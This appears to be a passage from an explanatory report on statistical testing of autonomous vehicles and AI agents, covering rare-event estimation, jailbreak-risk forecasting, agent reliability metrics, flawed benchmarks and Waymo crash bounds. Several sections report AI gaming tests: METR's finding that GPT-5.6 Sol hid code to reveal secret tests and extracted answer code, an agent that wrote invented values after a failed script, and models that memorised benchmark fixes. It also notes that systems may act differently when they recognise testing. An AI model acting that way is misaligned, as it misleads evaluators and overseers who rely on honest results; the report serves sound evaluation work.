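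The sampling plan that reduced 20 million runs to 700 would now need about 17 million runs for a 10 per cent error, compared with 6.7 million for random sampling at the new, higher failure rate. The plan makes glare and the van more probable, which leaves fewer runs with ordinary conditions, where most of the clock jumps that matter occur.

Testers can protect themselves by adding ordinary random runs. A batch of 300,000 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one clock jump, and takes far less computing than a batch of 20 million. Once the engineers know about the jump, they can estimate its contribution without simulating more collisions. A jump always causes a collision, so they only need to know how often jumps occur, which they can get from the clocks of cars in service.

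Adaptive stress testing would rank the clock jump (−11.5) above the collision with glare and a van (−12.2). But a sudden jump produces no near misses to guide the search, so the program might take as long to find it as random testing would. If the simulator cannot simulate a clock jump, none of these methods can find the failure, just as a coverage figure cannot include a factor missing from its list.

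### Rare outputs of language models

A language model can give a harmless answer to a prompt a million times and a harmful one the next time, because it draws each token at random. Yang and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They adjust the weights of a copy of the model until it gives harmful answers more often. They then sample answers from the copy and multiply each result by the answer's probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy.

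This ratio is a product over all the tokens. If the original model gives each of 50 tokens a probability only 10 per cent higher than the copy does, the answer's weight is 1.1 to the power of 50, or about 117. The training therefore penalises the copy for differing from the original at each token, and the penalty increases when the observed weights become too uneven.

To test the method against known answers, the team chose events such as a particular word appearing in the output. They could calculate the true probability of each event from the original model's next-token probabilities, without waiting for the word to appear. They tested 319 events, some with probabilities near one in a billion, on two small models. The results below are for GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, when it writes ten tokens. The method meets the standard of accuracy if 95 per cent of its estimates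 fall within a factor of ten of the true probability.

| Event | Probability | Random samples | Weighted samples | Change in computing cost, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen word (average of ten events) | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times lower |
| "the", "was" and "connect" in that order | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times lower |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times lower |
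| "the", "was" and "and" in that order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times higher |

The last row shows that training a copy is wasteful when the event is common enough to observe directly. Three words in any order are harder than three in a fixed order because the copy has to produce the different orderings in about the same proportions as the original. An estimate that ignored some orderings would be too low, as the robotaxi estimate was when it left out the clock jump.

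An AI agent deleting a customer's database is very different from these events. Nobody can calculate its true probability in advance, so nobody could check the estimate in the same way. The engineers would also need a signal to train the copy on. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, even though many delete commands do no harm. A signal that is too broad wastes samples, but one that omits a route to deletion can make the estimate far too low. Yang and colleagues report that an earlier method by Angell and colleagues reduced the samples needed for harmful outputs by a factor of 10 to 20, but those outputs had probabilities of around one in 10,000.

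### Extrapolating from the tail of a sample

Yang and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, but users write millions of different prompts, and the most dangerous of a million prompts is likely to be worse than the most dangerous of a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of prompts to predict how much worse it will be.

They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000, the elicitation probability is 0.0001, although a single test would almost certainly record a pass. The team then takes the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fits a straight line:

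log n = −a × s − b, where s = −log(−log p).

Here p is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, and the fit determines the constants a and b, where a is negative. On this line, the logarithm of p shrinks in magnitude by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if p is 10⁻⁶ at n = 100 and 10⁻⁴ at n = 1,000, the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4 in magnitude. The line then predicts that p will be about 0.002 at n = 10,000 and 0.017 at n = 100,000.

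Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72 per cent of the time.

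The combined risk can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

These forecasts assume that the prompts a model receives after release resemble those in the sample. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they tested forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled. If someone invents a new way to get past a model's refusals after release, the effect is equivalent to the clock jump, and the ten highest points in an older sample contain no information about it. The forecast line is also fitted to only those ten points, so a different sample can give a noticeably different line.

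An alternative is to optimise prompts until one causes the behaviour. Jones and colleagues warn that this can find prompts too unusual for anyone to write, and can miss others because the optimiser changed the wrong part of the input. Their forecast estimates frequency better, but engineers can use an optimised prompt to repair a specific failure.

### From simulation to the road

The methods for vehicles and aircraft all rely on simulators, because testers cannot restart a real street from a saved state and need to know the probability of every event they make more common. If glare occurs in one approach in 500 instead of the assumed one in 1,000, the robotaxi's failure rate doubles to ten in a million, and more runs with the wrong probability will not correct the estimate. If vans hide pedestrians three times as often when the sun is low, perhaps because both happen at rush hour, treating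 the two as independent makes the estimate three times too low.

Simulated sensor data can hide real failures or produce false ones. An artificial image may lack the streaks that low sun makes on a dirty lens, so the detector finds a pedestrian it would miss on the road. The detector may also miss a simulated pedestrian because the clothing has an unnatural texture. Some simulators skip images and give the planner a list of objects, which reduces the computation per run but cannot reveal the detector's mistakes. The ACAS X study made a similar simplification. Its simulated sensors had no noise and its simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a near-collision that required a false reading or a pilot who ignored an instruction.

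The behaviour of other people is harder to model. Engineers can fit models to recorded traffic, but a search for failures focuses on extreme behaviour that those recordings rarely contain. In the ACAS X study, some near-collisions depended on a pilot suddenly accelerating towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these to be even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the effect of the early traffic alerts pilots receive.

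Replaying recorded traffic avoids having to model people, but the recorded drivers cannot react to the car under test. If that car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded driver behind may run into it, and the testers would then count a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

Tests with different amounts of realism can partly make up for one another's weaknesses. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) recommends combining results from such tests throughout the development of US defence systems, since performance under controlled conditions may not match performance in the field. Feng and colleagues tested at an intermediate level of realism, with a real car on a test track responding to simulated traffic.

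To check a simulator against reality, engineers should compare the results of individual scenarios as well as the total number of failures, because the totals can be close even when many individual predictions are wrong. For example, suppose they stage 200 difficult scenarios on a track, with a soft dummy as the pedestrian. The simulator predicts failures in 40 scenarios and the real car fails in 50, but only 30 scenarios are in both groups. The simulator has then missed 20 real failures and predicted 10 that did not happen. Because results can vary by chance, the engineers should repeat the scenarios where the results differ before concluding that the simulator is wrong.

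The scenarios also have to come from both simulation and real driving. If the engineers stage only scenarios in which the simulated car failed, they can find false alarms but not failures that the simulator misses. To find those, they need to rebuild real collisions and near misses in the simulator and check whether the simulated car fails too.

Track tests can also improve the estimate. Low sun and a badly placed van coincide too rarely in service for the engineers to wait for them, but they can stage both together 100 times. If the car hits the dummy 65 times instead of the predicted 50, the estimated failure rate rises from 5 to 6.5 in a million. They can check the other two factors by counting how often glare and hidden pedestrians appear in recordings from the road.

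Real collisions are too few for a precise comparison, so the simulator can also be checked against more common events. If cars in service brake hard nine times per 1,000 miles and simulated cars only four times, the simulator is probably too easy, and there is little reason to trust its collision rate. A match on hard braking would be weaker evidence, since a simulator can reproduce everyday traffic well and still omit rare faults, such as a clock that jumps.

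## Scoring repeated runs and checking that the test is sound

An AI agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task and combine the results into a score. The usual score is the average share of runs that succeed, and it can be the same for agents that behave very differently. Suppose three customer-service agents each succeed in 90 per cent of runs. Agent A has a 90 per cent chance on every task. Agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the rest. Agent C always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth. If a tester runs each task five times and the runs are independent, the expected results are:

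| | Average success | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | almost 100% | 59% |
| Agent B | 90% | almost 100% | 66% |
| Agent C | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last column shows all-runs success, the share of tasks on which every run succeeds. For agent A it is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and for agent B it is (1 + 0.8⁵) ÷ 2, or 0.66. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting this measure, and also ask whether each run left the stored data correct and had no side effects.

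Which column matters depends on how people use the agent. A programmer who can test an agent's code automatically and retry when it fails would do best with A or B. If the agent repeats a task every weeknight and nobody looks at the result, agent A gets through a week without a failure on only 59 per cent of tasks. If each customer asks once, all three agents fail one customer in ten, and the average is enough to predict how many complaints will arrive. Even then, agent C is easier to manage, because the airline can find the tasks it always fails and send them to a person, whereas agent A has no tasks that it always fails.

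### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The Princeton University team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require searching the web, reading files or running code. An answer counts only if it matches the reference answer. In tau-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The team used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

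Each agent attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Small differences between runs remain even at zero, because a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

The team also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword each task five times, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In separate runs, it injected faults into calls with a probability of 0.2, or changed the format of the data and tools, for instance by renaming fields. After each task, it asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. It used the results to calculate twelve measures, each from 0 to 1.

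| Group | Measure | How the team calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | How far each task's success rate is from one half |
| | Types of action | How similar the mix of actions is between pairs of runs |
| | Order of actions | How few edits turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy |
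| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded tasks ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared error of the confidence |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
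| | Harm | One minus the average severity in tasks where it broke one |

The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks, p is the share of runs that succeeded on a task, and Σ adds up the tasks. With five runs, a task contributes 1 if the agent succeeded every time or never, 0.36 if one result differed from the other four, and 0.04 if the results split three to two. Agent C therefore scores 1.

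The number of runs affects this score. An agent that succeeds or fails at random, like a coin toss, should score 0, but a small number of tosses rarely splits evenly, so its expected score is 0.2 with five runs per task and 0.05 with 20. Consistency scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

Outcome consistency also scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success, so an agent that gets better can score worse. If an old model never solves a hard task, it scores 1 on that task. A new model that solves it in three runs out of five scores 0.04, although most users would prefer the new model. Outcome consistency is informative only alongside all-runs success, which would be 0 for both models on this task.

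For safety, the formula is

S = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm),

which is one minus the probability of breaking a rule times the average severity when that happens. Severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Suppose an agent breaks rules in seven tasks out of 100, each time with low severity. Its compliance is 0.93, its harm score is 0.75, and its safety is 1 − 0.07 × 0.25, or 0.9825. An agent with three low-severity violations and one high-severity one has the same safety score, though the one may have been a leak of customers' data.

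Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other measures would hide rare, severe failures. As the example shows, the safety score can hide them too, which is another reason to count each severity class separately.

### Calibration and discrimination

An airline could let an agent act alone when it is confident and call a person when it is not. Whether this works depends on two properties of the agent's confidence. Calibration means that the agent succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks for which it states 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

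Suppose two agents each succeed on 70 tasks out of 100. The first reports 70 per cent confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 30 failures. The second reports 95 per cent on every success and 90 per cent on every failure. It is badly overconfident, but the airline could send every task below 93 per cent to a person, which would catch exactly the 30 failures.

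The Brier score combines both properties. It is one minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first agent scores 0.79 and the second about 0.76, so the less useful agent scores higher. This matters for the Princeton results because their overall reliability score uses only the Brier score to measure predictability. A team that plans to use confidence as a filter should check discrimination separately.

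### What the study found

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA, whose open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways.

Outcome consistency stayed low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The scoring formula may also contribute, since a weak model that fails a task on every run gets the maximum consistency score.

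The agents mostly chose similar actions from run to run but took them in a different order. For example, an agent might look up the booking, check the fare rule and pay the refund on one run, then check the rule before looking up the booking on the next. The actions are the same, but turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three actions, so the order score is only 0.33. Some differences in order are harmless, but paying the refund before checking the rule is not.

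Tool faults did little damage, and most models scored close to the maximum. But the test was milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. According to the paper's pseudocode, the software around each call retried a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. A fault therefore outlasted the retries 10.5 per cent of the time, so only about 2 per cent of all calls returned a fault to the agent. Nine in ten of these faults were open failures such as timeouts, and *AgentCheck* found that agents handle open failures far better than plausible wrong data.

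Rewording the task reduced accuracy more than breaking the tools did, though the size of the loss varied widely between models. The losses were larger on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search. Most recent models lost little accuracy on tau-bench.

Calibration improved clearly in newer models, especially Anthropic's, although most agents remained severely overconfident on tau-bench. Discrimination improved on tau-bench, from a low starting point, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. For most models on tau-bench, setting aside the tasks they were least confident about worked no better than setting aside tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. An airline could not yet rely on most of these agents to call a person when they are likely to be wrong.

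Newer models also broke fewer rules on tau-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The study describes most violations as low or moderate in severity, but that depends partly on how it grouped the ratings. GPT-4o rated severity from 0 to 10. Its instructions described 6 to 8 as high, with the exposure of personal data as an example, but the scoring counted ratings up to 8 as medium, at half weight.

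### How far the results reach

The study covers two benchmarks, and with only 26 airline tasks, one task can change the average by almost four percentage points. The team used one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and another might have given different results. Deployed agents often run at a higher temperature, so they may be less consistent than the ones tested. The study measures behaviour on chosen tasks and does not estimate how often a deployed agent would fail, which would require knowing what its users will ask.

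The rewordings were not always equivalent to the originals. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names France and Paris, so the agent only has to find the population. A rewording that makes a task easier can hide a real sensitivity to wording, and if a rewording drops a detail, the test may count GPT-4o's mistake against the agent.

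Reliability needs its own measure while agents still fail, because two agents with equal accuracy can differ in whether anyone can predict their failures. A more basic objection to measuring it separately is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect and that people keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

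Arithmetic partly supports the objection. For a given average success rate, all-runs success over five independent runs is lowest when every task has the same chance of success and highest when each task either always succeeds or always fails. At an average of 90 per cent, it can be anywhere from 59 to 90 per cent, but at 99 per cent it must be between 95 and 99. Agents that have nearly mastered a set of tasks therefore have less room to be inconsistent on them.

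That helps less when users give a better agent harder work, on which it again succeeds only some of the time. High accuracy also does not show how severe the remaining failures are, or how the agent handles requests phrased in ways the benchmark did not include. Reliability is therefore worth measuring separately, at least until an agent is close to perfect on the work people actually give it.

### Errors in the benchmark

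All these measures assume that the benchmark marks correct answers as correct. In 2025, a group led by Cuadron found that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench had wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions. An agent that solved 90 per cent of the 26 sound tasks but got credit on only 30 per cent of the faulty ones would score 61 per cent overall.

Rabanser and colleagues compared the two versions and found higher accuracy on the sound tasks. Calibration also improved, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because a wrong answer key can reject the same correct answer on every run. The agent then appears to fail consistently, and repeating the test does not reveal the error in the key.

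Programming benchmarks have had similar problems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source projects. An agent receives the code and a description of a bug, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. Human reviewers checked the set before OpenAI released it in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

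They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 49, the tests required details that the description did not specify. For instance, one test required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working repair that used another name failed. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. The remaining seven had other faults.

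The 82 problems are 16.4 per cent of the full set, so an agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. The engineers looked only at problems that o3 often failed, so the audit does not show how common flaws are in the other 362. Problems whose tests accept broken repairs would mostly be among those that models pass.

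OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

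Within months, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation to use the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. It estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent over eight months.

The higher score is hard to reconcile with the audit. Human reviewers judged 34.1 per cent of the tasks to be broken. In 9.4 per cent of all tasks, the main problem was that the tests were too lenient. Most of the other 24.7 per cent should be hard to pass honestly, because the tests are too strict or the instructions are incomplete or misleading. An agent that failed all of that 24.7 per cent could score at most 75.3 per cent, so the best models must have passed some of those tasks, perhaps by guessing the missing details or already knowing the answers. According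 to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Reading the logs of individual runs can reveal shortcuts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports two on a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce results by running code. One agent found the answer in the benchmark's own data online, and another wrote invented values into a file after its script failed.

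### Models as judges

Where there is no reference answer, testers often ask a language model to judge the outputs. The judge also makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects a share r of good outputs and wrongly accepts a share a of bad ones, a system with a true success rate s will receive a reported rate of

s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × a.

Suppose r is 5 per cent and a is 10 per cent. A system that succeeds 80 per cent of the time will appear to succeed 78 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time will appear to reach 61. The judge's errors have reduced a gap of 20 points to 17. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true figure:

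s = (reported rate − a) ÷ (1 − r − a).

To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of outputs that includes both successes and failures. The correction fails if those rates differ between the systems being compared, for example because the judge makes the same mistakes as one of them.

The pattern of judging errors also affects the results of repeated runs. If an agent always succeeds but the judge rejects 5 per cent of its outputs at random, the agent will pass all five runs on only about 77 per cent of tasks and will seem inconsistent. If the judge instead rejects every output on the same 5 per cent of tasks, the agent will pass all five runs on 95 per cent of tasks and will seem unable to do the rest. Having the judge score the same output several times helps to separate the judge's variation from the agent's.

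The SWE-Bench Pro audit is a rare case where AI-assisted and human judgement can be compared on the same material. Software agents that could run the code inspected 286 suspicious tasks and passed their findings to a researcher, who labelled 200 tasks as broken. A parallel review by five engineers per task found 249. The largest difference was in lenient tests, which the agent process identified as the main problem in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4 per cent. OpenAI describes the agent process as conservative. The engineers could see the agent analysis after forming their own view, so the two reviews were not fully independent, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

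In the Princeton study, GPT-4o judged every rule violation, and the team lists human validation of those judgements as future work. Newer models had fewer recorded violations, but this could be partly because GPT-4o failed to recognise some.

### One model, three scores

A score can also depend on how the testers treat a success that broke the rules. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that task length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs.

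METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such runs.

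| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Leaving out the runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so it is not a neutral compromise. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

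Counting cheating as failure is right when measuring reliability, since a customer who forbids a method does not want the agent to use it. But it may underestimate what the model could do at its best, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Cheating that METR did not detect would raise the estimate. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour estimate depends partly on the prompt.

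A system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so good behaviour is weaker evidence when the test is easy to recognise. Testers also need to verify that the test environment is isolated, because an agent that gets out can affect real systems and invalidate the results.

### Checklist for a reported score

Someone who reads that an agent "scores 92 per cent" can ask:

1. Which version of the model, prompt, tools and settings did the testers use, and is it the version on offer?
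2. Is the figure an average, the share of tasks with at least one success, or the share with no failures, and over how many runs?
3. How many different tasks were there, and did the testers decide which to exclude before they saw the results?
4. Has anyone checked the tasks and answer key, including tasks that the agent passed?
5. Could the agent have seen the answers in training or looked them up during the test?
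6. Who or what judged the outputs, and how often did people disagree with those judgements?
7. How did the testers count cheating, timeouts and requests for human help, and what would the score be if they had counted them differently?
8. How many failures were severe?
9. How much did the score fall when the testers reworded the tasks or made the tools return wrong data?
10. Did the agent's maker have the right to block or change the publication?
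11. Were there enough tasks and runs to support the claim?

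## How much testing a reliability claim needs

An agent that completes 300 test tasks without a failure may still have a true failure rate above zero, because an agent that fails once in a thousand tasks would usually complete 300 without failing. To estimate how high the rate could plausibly be, assume that the agent fails on a share p of tasks and that the results are independent. The probability of no failures in n tasks is then (1 − p)^n. For 300 tasks, this is 22 per cent if p is 0.5 per cent, 5 per cent if p is 1 per cent, and 0.2 per cent if p is 2 per cent.

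Testers usually set the limit at 5 per cent and solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n tasks without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, or about 1 per cent for 300 tasks. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tasks would be less than 5 per cent. The same rule works when n is miles or hours of exposure. Each failure raises the bound, to about 4.7/n after one, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

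An agent has to be much more reliable than the claim requires to pass a 300-task test consistently when no failures are allowed. If its true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the 1 per cent the team wants to show, it still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once. A test of 473 tasks that allows one failure supports the same claim, and this agent would pass it 92 per cent of the time. But the team has to choose the plan before testing starts. If it extends a 300-task test to 473 tasks only after seeing a failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent will pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

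### Miles without a death

In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles.

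Waymo has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total was 127 million in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), so more than half of the miles have been driven since then. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that rate its fleet could drive 275 million miles in about 16 months.

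This mileage does not settle Kalra and Paddock's question. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has driven too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles, so even driving that far without a death would barely be enough to show a lower rate.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because they are more common. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the human benchmark. With three crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the rate is 7.8 ÷ 271.3, or about 0.03 per million miles. This is roughly a seventh of the benchmark rate of 0.21, so chance is unlikely to explain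 the difference.

The results for single cities vary in strength. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in three of them because it counted no such crashes there. The last column below applies the 3/n rule to each.

| City | Miles driven | Human benchmark per million miles | Upper bound for Waymo per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
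| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo's record in Los Angeles is good evidence that its cars are in fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In Atlanta, cars that crashed as often as human drivers would still have had a 15 per cent chance of avoiding serious crashes altogether.

A statistical bound also does not account for errors in the comparison. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, and it leaves a crash out of the serious-injury count while it waits for the police report. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it cannot support a claim about freeways.

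Other analyses also found large reductions in injuries and crashes. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries over about 56 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own comparison over about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

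IIHS reviewed 736 reports and counted only the 22 per cent describing crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. It found that Waymo had 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, though on a small sample. IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage, and could not calculate a rate for other companies because they do not have to publish their mileage.

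### Miles driven by earlier software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company argues for pooling them because most of the miles are recent and splitting them into smaller groups would make the results less precise. It also notes that studies of automatic braking routinely pool systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect the service has had so far, but a passenger today depends on one version, which may be better or worse than the average.

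Suppose a version covers 24 million miles in six weeks of service without a serious crash. The upper bound on its serious-crash rate is then 0.125 per million miles, still below the human benchmark. But a version five times worse than Waymo's pooled average would have a 27 per cent chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash, so Waymo could miss a large decline in safety. For deaths, 24 million miles without one give an upper bound more than eleven times the human rate.

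Testers can detect a change sooner by counting more common events. Waymo's cars have 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, or about 16 in 24 million miles. A version that doubled this rate would have about 32, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Counting these crashes helps detect faults that also cause minor injuries, but not a fault that rarely causes a crash but causes a deadly one when it does.

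The earlier miles are some evidence about the company's methods. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a development process that has produced n successful products in n attempts. If an observer starts with no opinion about how often the process works, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 good versions, the next still has one chance in 22 of falling short. They regard even this as optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

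Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by it. Waymo said it finished a software fix in November 2025 to keep its vehicles from passing stopped school buses, but most of the violations now under federal review came later, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

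### One failure in a billion

Aviation sets much stricter limits, commonly requiring airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini show why this is less extreme than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that barely met the requirement would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

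Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing a similar claim would need. A system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. If engineers test 10,000 copies at once, they should expect to wait a million hours, or 114 years, for the first failure.

Observing one failure does not show that the system meets the requirement. By the 3/n rule, the 10,000 copies would have to run without failure for about 342 years to support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. Butler and Finelli add that complete fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

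Reliability growth models seem to reduce the testing needed, because they use test results from earlier versions of a program to estimate the reliability of the latest one. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on almost every input at first and on about 0.08 per cent of inputs after six repairs. On the fitted curve, each repair reduced the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

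To keep the risk of failure over ten hours to one in a billion, a system that reads ten inputs a second can have a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10^−15 per input. On the fitted curve, the program would reach this after 23 repairs, but the later faults appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the curve held far beyond the data.

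Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it removes less of the remaining risk. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

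Reliability growth models can still predict accurately for modest reliability targets if the test inputs resemble those in service. Most also assume that a repair removes a fault without adding another, or average out the cases where it does add one. Either approach is harder to accept for a retrained learning system, because retraining may change its behaviour on any input.

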